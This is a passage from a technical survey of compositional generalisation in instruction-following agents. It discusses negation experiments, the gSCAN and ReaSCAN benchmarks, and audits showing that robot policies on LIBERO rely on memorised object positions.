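The agents did much worse with "not". The Unity room again held two objects in random positions, and the instruction named one of them. For "find a box" the agent had to look at the box, and for "find [something that is] not a box" it had to look at the other object. The agents learned the positive instruction for every object but the negative one for only some. Hill and colleagues then tested the negative instruction on eight objects, such as a teddy and a cushion, that it had not been paired with in training. An agent choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

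| Objects with "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent in the first row never learned "not" as a separate word. The six training objects were a basketball, a book, a bottle, a candle, a comb and a block. An agent can follow "not a book" perfectly by treating it as the name of a group of the other five. It would need six such groups, one for each training object, and none of them covers "not a teddy".

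This explains why the agent failed to generalise, but not why it scored below chance. That was probably because the agent had so far been rewarded for going to the teddy whenever an instruction contained "teddy". The agent had memorised a link between a word and an object, so placing objects at random could neither reveal the problem nor prevent it.

Training with more words helps substantially, but the agent still makes errors. If it either understands the instruction or guesses between the two objects, 0.60 means it understood 20% of the time, and 0.78 means 56%. Hill and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between agents. The set of 100 also added new kinds of object, including furniture and appliances, so greater variety may explain part of the gain.

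León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught negation with only six objects, so a hundred examples are not always necessary. They used two flat worlds made of square tiles and gave instructions as short formulas, such as one for "get something different from copper". In one world, the instruction included a picture of the object, so the agent had no nouns to learn.

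An agent can earn a good reward just by moving efficiently and touching everything, so León and colleagues built maps with two objects, one that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. They ran each agent with reliable instructions, which pointed to the rewarded object, and with deceptive ones, which pointed to the penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should do well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones.

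On ordinary test maps with new objects, a standard image network from earlier Atari research scored 2.87, on a scale where random walking scores 1, while a network designed to match the tile grid scored only 1.8. But on the two-object maps with negated instructions, the Atari network scored 3.82 when the instructions were reliable and 3.81 when they were deceptive, so it was ignoring them. The grid-matched network scored 2.20 and 0.44 respectively, so it had learned "not" despite its lower score on the ordinary maps.

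León and colleagues also tested the type of network Hill and colleagues used. After full training with 20 objects, it earned slightly more from deceptive negated instructions (1.61) than from reliable ones (1.18), although results varied a lot between runs. The 40% score showed the same kind of reversal. When the researchers instead kept the version that did best on a separate set of objects, it earned 3.09 with reliable instructions and 1.26 with deceptive ones. They concluded that the network first learns "not" as a separate element and then, with too much training, fuses it with each noun.

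Whether an agent combines "not" with a new noun therefore depends on the image network and when training stops, as well as on the number of words. However, these easier results come from simple worlds, and the successful network relied on its designers knowing the tile size.

### Seeing the room from above or from inside

Hill and colleagues also asked whether the environment affects recombination. They rebuilt the tasks in a 9-by-9 grid world that the agent sees from above. The agent lifts an object by stepping onto its square and puts it on the bed by carrying it to the bed's square.

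For the comparison, they made the putting task harder in both worlds by reducing the number of objects. The agent practised putting with three objects and was tested on seven others that it had only lifted. Each figure below is an average over five agents, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task and environment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, grid world | 0.99 | 0.91 (0.09) |
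| Colour and shape, 3D room | 0.98 | 0.97 (0.04) |
| Putting, grid world with fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 (0.14) |
| Putting, grid world with view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 (0.14) |
| Putting, 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 (0.06) |

The score of 0.63 in the 3D room is well below the 90% or more that agents reached in the earlier putting test, where they had practised putting with about 18 objects rather than three. This suggests that the number of practised objects matters for verbs as well as for "not", although the tasks also differ in other ways, such as the later one having only the bed as a destination.

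Accuracy on new objects fell to 0.40 with a fixed view from above, even though the agents had mastered the training task. Some put the wrong object on the bed and others hesitated until time ran out, and the score counts both as failures.

Centring the view on the agent raised the score to 0.60, possibly because fewer different pictures then call for the same action. Suppose the bed is one square above the agent. From a fixed viewpoint, this scene looks different for almost every square the agent can stand on, and the network could learn a separate response to each picture. When the view moves with the agent, the bed always appears just above the centre of the picture, so a single response covers every location. That response is more likely to work when the agent is carrying something new.

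Hill and colleagues ran control experiments to exclude two other explanations. The first was that the agent generalised better because it had to remember more, since the centred view showed only 5 by 5 squares and the bed was often out of sight. The researchers gave other agents a centred view large enough to keep the whole room visible. These agents scored 0.64, so the improvement did not come from hiding part of the room.

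The second explanation is that agents with the fixed view lost track of their own position, because an object they picked up covered them on the screen. Agents with the centred view were always in the middle. Hill and colleagues made the agent visible behind the object, but accuracy stayed low, at 0.38.

Five agents per condition is a small number for these comparisons. The 95% interval for the rise from 0.40 to 0.60 runs from about zero to 40 points, so that result alone is borderline. It is more convincing alongside the control, in which agents that could see the whole room also did far better than those with a fixed view and varied much less among themselves. In the colour and shape task, the difference between the grid world and the 3D room could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

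### Moving agents and still images

The centred view accounts for nearly all of the 3D room's advantage in putting, so little of it can be due to the room's richer images. The evidence that varied images help comes from a different experiment, on colour and shape in DeepMind Lab. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier to tell, from only the first frame of each episode, whether the named object was on the left or the right. The classifier used the same network as the agent, apart from the last layer. On new pairs of colour and shape, the classifier scored 0.80 and the moving agent scored 1.00.

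Hill and colleagues compare the agent's experience to data augmentation, in which developers of image recognition systems add shifted, cropped or recoloured copies of each training picture. As the agent walks towards a red ball, the ball looks larger, moves across the picture and appears from new angles, while the instruction stays the same. Details that hold for only one view stop being useful, so the network has to rely on features the views share, such as the colour and the round outline, which it also needs for new combinations.

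The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of varied training views. The agent can walk up to objects during the test too, so it sees them better than the classifier does. Hill and colleagues suggest that distance is one reason the classifier reached only 0.95 on its training instructions, and distance would also lower its test score. In addition, the agent learned from rewards, while the classifier learned from correct answers. Training a classifier on many frames from each episode and testing it on single frames would show how much the varied views contribute on their own.

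The classifier's 0.80 is also close to the 0.75 that a network could score by using only one of the two words. The classifier may have recognised colours and shapes separately without reliably combining them in new pairs.

### Easy lifting and the interpolation objection

Near-perfect lifting is good evidence that the agent can select the named object and apply the named action to it, but weak evidence that it can adapt a movement to a new object. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in their room hardly depends on an object's shape. The agent doesn't need to work out how to grip a helicopter, because the movement that lifts a mug also lifts a helicopter. Putting tests the ability to adapt a little more, since the shape of a held object affects whether it hits something on the way.

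A more general objection is that the network is interpolating in all these tests, filling gaps between examples it has already seen. The red hat, for instance, was new, but the agent had trained on red objects of eight other shapes and on hats in eight other colours. Hill and colleagues do not argue over the term, but reply that the test differs categorically from the training data because the tested combinations never occurred in training.

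That reply rules out a lookup policy that stores one response per instruction, but it doesn't settle how far an agent can go beyond its examples, because training included 96 of the 100 pairs. Hill and colleagues withheld a larger share in another grid-world task, where half of all combinations of colour and shape never appeared in training, even as wrong choices. The room held four objects of one kind and four of another, and the agent had to collect one kind and avoid the other. Agents told which kind to collect scored 0.88 on new combinations.

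Other agents got no instruction and had to infer the right kind of object from the reward for their first pick. They scored 0.87, counting only the episodes in which that first pick was right. So the agents could recombine colours and shapes without language.

A larger study, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), used a much messier environment. Its agents learned from recordings of people giving each other instructions in a virtual playroom. The researchers picked one combination at random, orange ducks, and deleted all 23,000 episodes containing one, whether or not anyone mentioned it. They kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. When told to "lift an orange duck" in a randomly arranged room, an agent trained on the remaining episodes succeeded almost as often as one trained on all the data.

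In this test, both the object and the phrase were new to the agent. The room also contained ducks of other colours, so an agent that ignored "orange" would often have lifted the wrong one. But the test did not guarantee that another orange object was within reach, and without one, an agent that ignored "duck" would still have succeeded.

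## gSCAN: one training set and several kinds of novelty

The studies in Doom and in DeepMind's rooms mostly needed a separate training run for each kind of new combination. The benchmark gSCAN ("grounded SCAN") tests seven kinds of new combination with a single training set, so the same trained network can pass one test and fail another. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) builds gSCAN on SCAN, an earlier text-only test in which a command like "jump twice" always translates into the same actions. In gSCAN, the right actions also depend on where the objects are.

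### The grid and the commands

The world is a 6 by 6 grid that holds the agent and up to 12 objects. The network receives the grid as a list of numbers for each cell, not as a picture. Each list has separate slots for colour, shape and size, and for the agent's position and heading. A yellow square and a yellow circle therefore have the same "yellow" entry, so the network does not have to learn to recognise yellow from an image.

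A command consists of a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description such as "the small red circle", and sometimes an adverb that changes how the agent moves. "Cautiously" means looking both ways before each step, and "while spinning" means turning left four times for every square travelled. Objects of size 1 and 2 are light and move one square per push, while objects of size 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes per square.

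The network learns by imitation from 367,933 examples, each of which pairs a command and a grid with the correct sequence of actions (walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right). It receives the grid only once, at the start, so it must output the whole sequence without checking its position along the way. Scoring is by exact match, so an answer counts only if every action is right.

### The random split as a control

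One test set, the random split, contains nothing systematically new. All its commands occur in training, each in 177 different situations on average. For example, an agent that has learned to walk to a small red circle in row 2, column 3 may have to reach one in row 1, column 4. The first network that Ruis and colleagues tried scored 97.7% on 19,282 such examples.

This result shows that the network can read the grid, find a described object and write a correct route to it. A general inability to do the task therefore can't explain its failures on other tests, and if the same weights fail on red squares, the cause must involve red squares.

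Memorising an answer for each command would also fail on the random split, because the same command has many different correct answers. Memorising an answer for each whole scene would not work well either. *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) compared test grids with training grids and found that even the closest match differed in about 10 of the 36 squares, equivalent to moving five objects.

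Ruis and colleagues count only 76,033 distinct combinations of command, target position and answer in the training set, so each occurs about five times on average. A random-split example may well repeat one of these combinations with different surrounding objects, so its route is less likely to be new than its layout.

### What each split withholds

Each of the other test sets tests one thing withheld from training. The table gives scores for the first network and a later one from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). Scores are exact-match percentages, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets where it is large.

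| Split | In training | In the test | First network | Later network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every command | The same commands, other grids | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Yellow squares | Yellow squares as targets, but only as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square" | "Walk to the yellow square" | 55.0 (39.4) | 99.9 |
| Red squares | Red squares in the background, never as targets | "Walk to the red square" | 23.5 (21.8) | 99.3 |
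| New direction | Targets in every direction except south-west | A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| Relative size | A circle of size 2 as "the circle" or "the big circle" | The same circle as "the small circle", next to a larger one | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Heavy square | Pulling squares of size 3, pushing other heavy objects | Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5 (6.8) | 100.0 |
| New adverb | One example with "cautiously" | Other commands with "cautiously" | 0 | 0 |
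| Adverb with verb | "Pull", and "while spinning" with other verbs | "Pull the circle while spinning" | 22.7 (4.6) | 22.2 |

A ninth test, on length, uses a separate training set with a 12-by-12 grid. The first network was trained on answers of up to 15 actions and scored 2.1% on longer ones.

The 55% for yellow squares is an average of three runs with a spread of 39 points, so it isn't typical of a single run. Some copies of the network must have recombined "yellow" and "square" well and others hardly at all, though they differed only in their random start.

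The results for red squares are a clearer sign of memorisation. When the command was "the red square", the network succeeded 8.5% of the time, with little variation between runs, whereas picking one of the six objects at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. The network had seen red squares in the background throughout training but never as a destination, and it seems to have learned not to choose them, much as Hill and colleagues' agents had learned to go to the teddy. However, in 47% of its failures on this split, the network's attention (the weights that determine which squares influence its output) was mostly on the correct square, so choosing the wrong object may not explain every failure.

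Ruis and colleagues also tried creating extra training examples by swapping words that occur in similar contexts. This turned other targets into red squares 83,887 times, and success on "the red square" rose to 98%. But red squares were then no longer new as targets, so the gain came from wider training coverage and is little evidence about recombination.

In the relative-size test, the network seems to have followed every part of the command except the size word. It scored 53% when the command also named the colour. The program always places two sizes of the target object, so an agent that recognises the colour and shape but guesses the size would score 50%.

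Pushing the heavy square was the only new combination that the first network handled well. In training, the network had pulled squares of this size thousands of times and had pushed equally large circles and cylinders, so a simple rule ("size 3 needs two pushes") was enough. Lifting a new object in DeepMind's room was easy for the agent for a similar reason.

### Do the distractors force the agent to use every word?

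The objects around the target are meant to show whether an agent ignores part of the description. When a command includes a size word, the program always adds an object of the same kind in another size.

For colour and shape, the program leaves this to chance. Given "the red square", it creates one object for each of the 11 other pairs of colour and shape and keeps five of them at random. Two of the 11 are red and three are square. The probability that at least one of each survives, so that the agent needs both words, is

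$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{5} + \binom{8}{5} - \binom{6}{5}}{\binom{11}{5}} \approx 0.62$$

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) counted the test examples and found that both the colour and shape words were needed to identify the target in 62.7% of the yellow-square examples and 62.5% of the red-square ones. In most of the rest, the colour alone was enough.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that reads only the colour and guesses among the matching objects would score about 61% on commands without a size word, and one that reads only the shape would score about 48%. The first network's 55% on yellow squares could therefore come from reading only one of the two words. The later network must use both words to reach 99%, even though the distractors are weak.

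### Attention in both directions

In the first network, the words of the command influence which grid cells it attends to, but the cells don't influence how it processes the words. Qiu and colleagues used a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers. Its cross-modal attention lets each word draw information from the cells and each cell draw information from the words. A cell that contains a yellow square can then draw on both "yellow" and "square" in the command.

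With this network, accuracy on both colour-and-shape splits rose above 99%. Without the cross-modal attention, it fell to 31% on yellow squares and 32% on red squares, but stayed at 97% on the random split. Two networks can therefore score almost the same on familiar commands and differ by more than 65 points on new combinations.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, worked out how attention can do this. They reduced the task to pointing at the right square given two words, such as "red cylinder", and trained a transformer with a single attention layer. The score of grid square $i$ turned out to be approximately

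$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij} s_j$$

where $C$ is the set of words in the command, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that the square pays to word $j$, and $s_j$ is what that word contributes. A term is large only if the word matches the object on the square. A red cylinder collects two large terms, a red circle or a blue cylinder one, and a green square none, so the red cylinder wins. This is the adding-up step that the gated network in Doom left to its later layers.

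The small network pointed correctly at red circles in 100% of tests, although no red circle had appeared in training, even as background. An agent that works this way recombines what it knows. But the sum is easy to learn because the grid encodes colour and shape separately, which a camera image does not.

Cross-modal attention helps with some kinds of novelty but hurts with others. Qiu and colleagues built a second task in which the command describes a target by its position relative to another object, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". When training withheld targets directly north of their reference object, the network scored 59% on them with cross-modal attention and 86% without. For targets to the south-west, the scores were 50% and 87%. Sikarwar and colleagues later got above 96% on both with a modified transformer, so the drop in accuracy isn't inherent to attention.

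The network also needed a lot of training data. When Qiu and colleagues cut the training set, most scores dropped markedly once less than about 40% of it remained, which is roughly 145,000 examples for some 430 different commands. They then removed one shape, one colour and one adverb, which left about 110,000 examples, and the network needed more than 80% of those. People study recombination partly because it ought to reduce how often a learner has to see everything, but here it appeared only after the network had seen each command in hundreds of grids.

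### Finding the object and composing the actions

Scores stayed about the same on the new-direction split and both adverb splits. Exact match doesn't distinguish between going to the wrong object and going to the right one in the wrong manner, so Qiu and colleagues also checked where the agent ended up.

| Split | Every action correct | Ends on the correct square |
|---|---|---|
| New adverb ("cautiously") | 0% | 98% |
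| Adverb with verb ("pull ... while spinning") | 22% | 88% |
| New direction (south-west) | 0% | 0% |

In the adverb splits, the agent usually found the right object but left out some of the turns. Judged by exact match alone, it would have seemed to understand almost nothing.

Sikarwar and colleagues object that the endpoint mixes two abilities, identifying the target and navigating to it. Pushing and pulling complicate it further by moving the agent away from where the target stood. To separate the two abilities, the team added the number of the target's square to the command, in both training and testing, so the network no longer had to find the target. It still scored 0% for the new direction, 0% for the new adverb and 23% for pulling while spinning, so not knowing where the target was can't have been the obstacle.

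They also conclude that locating the target is the main difficulty in most of the other gSCAN splits, because scores were close to 100% with the hint. This doesn't follow, since their network already scored at least 99.8% on those splits without the hint.

#### Walking south-west

The agent failed on the new direction even though it can walk west and can walk south, and the first network's attention was on the correct square. The agent always starts facing east, so to go west and then south it must turn left twice, walk, turn left once more and walk again. No training answer has that pattern. The agent typically walked the full distance in one direction and then failed to make the last turn. Qiu and colleagues' agent ended in the correct row or column nearly 80% of the time but never on the correct square.

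An agent that could observe the grid again after walking west would find the target due south, which is a familiar situation. *Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) added this step to the first network. The network predicts one action, a program updates the grid, and the network receives the new grid before predicting the next action. This change alone raised the score on the new direction to only 3.1%. Only randomising the agent's starting heading gave 0.3%, and the two changes together gave 43.6%.

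Even that figure is too low. A target to the south-west can be reached by two equally short routes, and exact match accepts only the one in the answer key. On plain walking commands, the agent reached the target in 86% of cases, and in more than a third of those successes it took a route that exact match counts as wrong. Some of these routes began with a mistake that the agent then corrected.

The random heading changes what the test measures, because the turns that take an agent south-west from one heading take it north-east from another. Training now contains the required sequence of turns, and only the direction is new. The second look also raised the score on the length test from 2.1% to 84.4%, with the original headings.

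The agents in Doom and in DeepMind's rooms look again after every step, so they hardly face this problem. A score of zero on gSCAN's new direction is evidence about planning a whole route without looking again, and doesn't show a general inability to combine "south" with "west".

#### Pulling while spinning

The length of the answers could also have explained the low score on "pull" with "while spinning". According to Spilsbury and colleagues, the correct answers in this split average 43 actions, compared with 14 in training. If a network gets each action right 98% of the time, independently, it completes 14 actions without an error in 75% of cases but 43 actions in only 42%.

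However, the errors do not look like random slips. Qiu and colleagues' five runs averaged 22.16%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. On a test of more than 38,000 examples, independent slips alone would make the runs differ by about 0.2 points, so the network must be failing on nearly the same examples every time.

A graph network, which passes information between the objects in the grid, did somewhat better on this split. It reached 33.6% in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020), but with a spread of 21 points between runs. Spilsbury and colleagues then raised the score to 80%. Their method gives a transformer worked examples along with the command:

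1. One network takes the command ("pull the red circle while spinning") and generates similar ones, such as "push the red circle while spinning" and "pull the red circle hesitantly".
2. A second network, trained in the ordinary way, answers these easier commands in the same grid.
3. A third network reads up to 16 of the resulting pairs and then answers the original command.

During training, the researchers shuffled the names of the actions at every step, so "walk" might stand for a right turn in one example and for a pull in the next. The third network therefore had to infer the pattern from the examples instead of relying on fixed meanings. Without the shuffling, it scored only 18%.

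The layout also mattered. When the researchers used hand-written rules to select ideal examples, the network scored 86% with examples from the same grid and 0% with examples from other grids. Some of the ideal examples may have contained the answer itself, so the 86% is an upper limit.

The same method reached only 3% on the new direction, south-west, and 0% on "cautiously". Spilsbury and colleagues attribute these failures to how rarely the required forms appear in the training data. Once the action names are shuffled, "four left turns, then pull" has the same form as many training answers, such as "four left turns, then push". But only 6% of the training data has the form needed for south-west, and 0.0001% has the form needed for "cautiously". The network recombines actions when it has already been trained on the same pattern with other action names.

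The "cautiously" test is closer to learning a new word than to recombining old ones, because the network has to work out the word's meaning from one example. Even with 50 examples, the first network scored only 4.6%.

### ReaSCAN: harder distractors and a test with two right answers

Weak distractors were one of four problems that Wu and colleagues found in gSCAN. Word order is also irrelevant, because even "square red the to walk" has only one possible meaning. Shorter descriptions come with fewer distractors, so a random guess is right one time in twelve for "the small red square" but one time in two for "the square". Finally, most of the objects in a grid could change places without changing the right answer.

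Their replacement, ReaSCAN, uses longer commands that identify an object by its relations to others. In one command, the agent must push a small blue cylinder that is in the same column as both a big green circle and a red square. The program chooses distractors based on specific mistakes an agent could make. One distractor would be the target if one attribute in the command were different, another would be the target if two descriptions swapped attributes, and others satisfy only one of the two conditions.

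This made a large difference even without held-out combinations. On commands with two conditions, a network like the first gSCAN network scored 90% with random distractors and 53% with the deliberate ones. Evidently, it could get many answers right with random distractors while using only part of the command. The graph network's score dropped by only one point in the same comparison. On new combinations, however, its score fell from 99% on gSCAN to 92% on ReaSCAN for yellow squares, and from 80% to 42% for red squares. ReaSCAN's longer commands may account for some of these drops.

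A high score on ReaSCAN is poor evidence that an agent copes with new arrangements of objects, and in this respect ReaSCAN is weaker than gSCAN. Spilsbury and colleagues found that nearly all of its test grids are identical or almost identical to a training grid, probably because the program that generated them wrote many commands for each grid. The held-out commands are still new, and an agent that memorised one answer per grid would fail because the same grid needs different answers to different commands.

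Sikarwar and colleagues found two further flaws. Some ReaSCAN objects are boxes with another object inside. Where the two shared a grid square, the benchmark added their codes together, so a red box containing a blue circle had the same code as a blue box containing a red circle. When the researchers gave the box its own slots in the code, their transformer's score on one of the splits rose from 73% to 86%.

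The other flaw is in a split that tests nested descriptions. One command sends the agent to a red square "that is" in the row of a blue cylinder "that is" in the column of a green circle. A person would take the second "that is" to describe the cylinder. In training, "that is" and "and" both always described the target, so nothing in the data indicated that they should ever differ. None of the networks that Sikarwar and colleagues compared reached 30% on this split, and their own network gave the same answer 93% of the time when they replaced the second "that is" with "and".

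The network had learned one of two readings that fitted its training equally well, but the benchmark counted only the other as correct. CoinRun's agents faced the same ambiguity between "get the coin" and "keep moving right". When the researchers added some nested commands to the training set and tested on commands nested one level deeper, the network scored 86%. Spilsbury and colleagues' worked-example method later reached 66% on the original split.

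In *Syntax-Guided Transformers*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2023) let each word attend only to words it is grammatically connected to. This raised the score on commands with an extra condition from 76% to 93%, and the average over ReaSCAN's held-out splits from 82% to 85%. The score on the unfair split fell from 27% to 22%. On gSCAN, the network still scored 0% on the new direction and the new adverb, and 24% on pulling while spinning. This is to be expected, since the change affects only how the network processes the command.

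Both transformer studies chose which version of the network to keep by testing it on a sample from the held-out splits. León and colleagues showed in their work on "not" how much the choice of stopping point can matter, so these scores may be somewhat higher than they would be if that choice had not used the new combinations.

### Language models in text grids

Large language models are trained on so much text that testers cannot keep "yellow square" out of the training data, so Spilsbury and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Testers can also avoid the problem by using invented names.

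Sikarwar and colleagues described a 3-by-3 grid in text and asked two early language models, GPT-3 and Codex, to locate an object such as "the red circle". Each prompt included 30 worked examples. When the grid was described in ordinary words, Codex was right 95% of the time and GPT-3 65%. They then described the grid in made-up words, with "dax" for red and "qon" for circle, but kept the question in English. Codex fell to 25% and GPT-3 to 30%, although the worked examples contained enough information to deduce the translations.

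With only 20 test questions and six or seven objects in a grid, those two scores are hardly distinguishable from guessing. When the worked examples spelled out the translation ("red means dax and circle means qon"), Codex recovered to 70%, but GPT-3 scored only 25%. So Codex could use the new words once the examples showed it how to translate them first. Both models are several generations old, and the result can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

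In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used GPT-3 only to turn each gSCAN command into a few logical facts and left the rest to a logic program. The system scored 100%, including on the splits on which every trained network had failed. But people had written the rules for moving around the grid and carrying out the actions, so the system didn't have to learn how to pull while spinning. Its score shows that the benchmark is solvable and that GPT-3 can parse short commands.

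*Grid-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for language models, measures something closer to gSCAN's blind route-planning. It gives a model a starting grid, explicit rules and a list of events, and asks for the complete final grid. It tests whether the model can keep track of changes, and doesn't depend on withholding combinations. The share of completely correct grids fell sharply for all six models as the list of events grew. Models with similar exact-match scores also differed considerably in how many squares they got wrong, which exact match doesn't show, as with gSCAN's adverb splits.

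## LIBERO: test scenes that barely differ from training scenes

Unlike the networks in gSCAN, a robot policy has to find a bowl in a camera image and then steer an arm precisely enough to grasp it. Developers of VLAs most often measure this on LIBERO, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot arm, and several VLAs had scored above 95% on it by late 2025. But the test scenes are nearly copies of the training scenes, so a high score is weak evidence that the policy looks for the bowl.

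### Four suites of tasks

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, and people steered the simulated arm through 50 demonstrations of each. The tasks come in four suites:

| Suite | What the tasks share | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
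| Spatial (10 tasks) | Put a bowl on a plate, with the same set of objects | Which of two identical bowls to take, such as the one next to the ramekin |
| Object (10 tasks) | Put a grocery item in a basket | Which item to take, such as the soup or the milk |
| Goal (10 tasks) | The same objects in the same places | What to do, such as opening a drawer or putting the bowl on the stove |
| LIBERO-100 (100 tasks) | No single feature | Objects, places and goals all vary |

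Developers usually report scores on the first three suites and on ten long tasks from the fourth, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

The Goal suite uses the same scene for every task, so a policy needs the instruction to know what to do. But because the layout is fixed, memorising which actions go with each instruction would be enough. In the Spatial and Object suites, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so memorising which actions go with each arrangement could also work.

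This design was reasonable for studying lifelong learning, which includes testing whether a robot can still do its first task after learning its tenth. It became a problem when other researchers used the same tasks to measure how well a VLA understands scenes and instructions. In the first experiments on LIBERO, Liu and colleagues found that their networks did no better with an encoding of the full task description than with an encoding of the task's ID. This hinted that the networks may have used the description only to look up which learned task to perform.

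*LIBERO-PRO* reports that each LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see.

### The placement radius

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measured these differences without running any policy. Each LIBERO task comes with 50 saved starting states. For an object $o$ in task $t$, let $x_t^o(s)$ be its position on the table in saved state $s$, and let $S_t$ be the set of those states. The placement radius is

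$$R_t(o) = \min_{c} \max_{s \in S_t} \lVert x_t^o(s) - c \rVert$$

This is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all 50 positions. The centre $c$ of that circle is the best single point to memorise, and $R_t(o)$ is the object's greatest distance from it. If the radius is 1 cm, an arm that always reaches for the centre never misses by more than 1 cm.

Each task also has a definition file, which declares a square region from which the target's position should come. Allada and colleagues compared the declared squares with the saved states:

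| Suite | Side of declared square | Spread in saved states | Mean placement radius of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm | 2.15 cm |
| Goal | 2.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 1.48 cm |
| Long | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 3.10 cm |
| Object | 5.0 cm | 0.0–1.9 cm | 0.30 cm |

The Object suite doesn't vary the target's position across the region it declares. In six of its ten tasks, the target is at the same point in all 50 states, to floating-point precision. The ten targets share two places, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each. A policy with two stored reaching movements could cover the whole suite if it could choose between them.

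Whether a few centimetres matter depends on the gripper, so Allada and colleagues ran a test on one task, picking up a can of alphabet soup. They used a fixed pick-and-place routine that involves no learning and moves to the coordinates it receives. In the lookup condition, the routine received only the average saved positions of the soup and the basket, with no camera image or instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When the researchers drew the soup's position from the full 5 cm square, the routine succeeded in 10 of 30. With the true positions it succeeded in all 30, so the arm could handle the new positions.

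A gripper that tolerates a miss of up to 1.8 cm would produce about the same drop from 25 to 10, because a circle of that radius covers 40% of the square. A second experiment is roughly consistent with this tolerance. Allada and colleagues shifted the stored grasping point by fixed distances in two tasks, with ten trials per task. The routine succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with no shift, 9 with a 2 cm shift, and none with a 4 cm shift.

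The experiment shows that a lookup can succeed on the saved states of this task. Allada and colleagues stress that it covers one task and one routine, and that they have not shown that any trained policy uses the shortcut. They also tried a version in which a trained network supplied the coordinates. Its successes fell from 19 to 13 out of 30, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.18) or because the network had not been trained on the new positions.

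### Two remembered places

*Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines a trained policy, the version of OpenVLA that its developers trained on the Object suite. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA with about 7 billion parameters. Each scene in the suite has six standard places, which hold the target and five other groceries. In training, the target always stood in one of the same two places. These are about 22 cm apart according to the paper's coordinates, which matches the distance that Allada and colleagues measured.

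Pang and colleagues put each target in all six places, first with the other groceries present and then without them. They also tried four extra places with the target alone. They ran ten trials of each combination. OpenVLA never succeeded outside the two training places, even at an extra place whose centre was about 7 cm from one of them. In the training places, it never succeeded more than half the time.

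In individual episodes, the arm headed straight for one of the two training places, apparently at random, and did not correct itself if that place was empty. Removing the other groceries made almost no difference.

Difficult movements can't explain all of these failures. When the tomato sauce stood in the first training place, the arm sometimes went to the second. OpenVLA had practised reaching for both places, so in these cases it chose the wrong target. The wrong target was also a place from training, as we would expect from a lookup policy.

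The low scores in the training places still need an explanation, because *LIBERO-PRO* reports 99% for OpenVLA on the unaltered Object suite. Pang and colleagues had the simulator build each scene afresh rather than load the saved starting states. This slightly shifts the objects, the basket and the gripper. Perhaps OpenVLA had been using some detail of the saved scenes to choose between its two movements, and the shifts removed it. But the shifts may also have made OpenVLA worse at everything, including finding the target.

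The arm also cannot have chosen between the two places by coin toss and then grasped reliably. With ten tasks, two training places and ten trials each, a fair coin would almost certainly have produced more than five successes in at least one set of ten trials. Either the arm often reached the right place but failed to complete the task, or its choices were not independent from one trial to the next.

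### LIBERO-PRO: swapping, sliding and removing objects

*LIBERO-PRO* covers all four commonly used suites. It compares OpenVLA with π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence. It changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Each task gets 50 episodes.

The main position test swaps the positions of objects. The three policies scored between 82% and 99% on the unaltered suites. After the swap, OpenVLA scored zero on all 40 tasks, and π0 scored zero on 38 of them and 10% on the other two.

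π0.5 did better, with 38% on the Goal suite, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long. But the 38% is an average of extremes. π0.5 scored between 88% and 98% on four Goal tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and exactly zero on the other six. Since a swap gives each task one new arrangement with small variations, its 50 episodes resemble one trial repeated 50 times. Counted by arrangement, π0.5 succeeded in four out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

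A general but imperfect ability to find objects would normally produce middling scores on many tasks. In the four successful tasks, the swap may have put the objects where a movement from another training task happened to work, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

#### Sliding the target

A second position test slides only the target, and only in the Object suite. *LIBERO-PRO* reports that OpenVLA and π0 fall to zero beyond 0.2 "units" and π0.5 beyond 0.4, without defining the unit. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, worked out from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the limits are 14 cm and 28 cm. They also ran π0.5 on the sliding test themselves, with 200 episodes per distance:

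| Distance moved | π0.5, along one side of the table | π0.5, along the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
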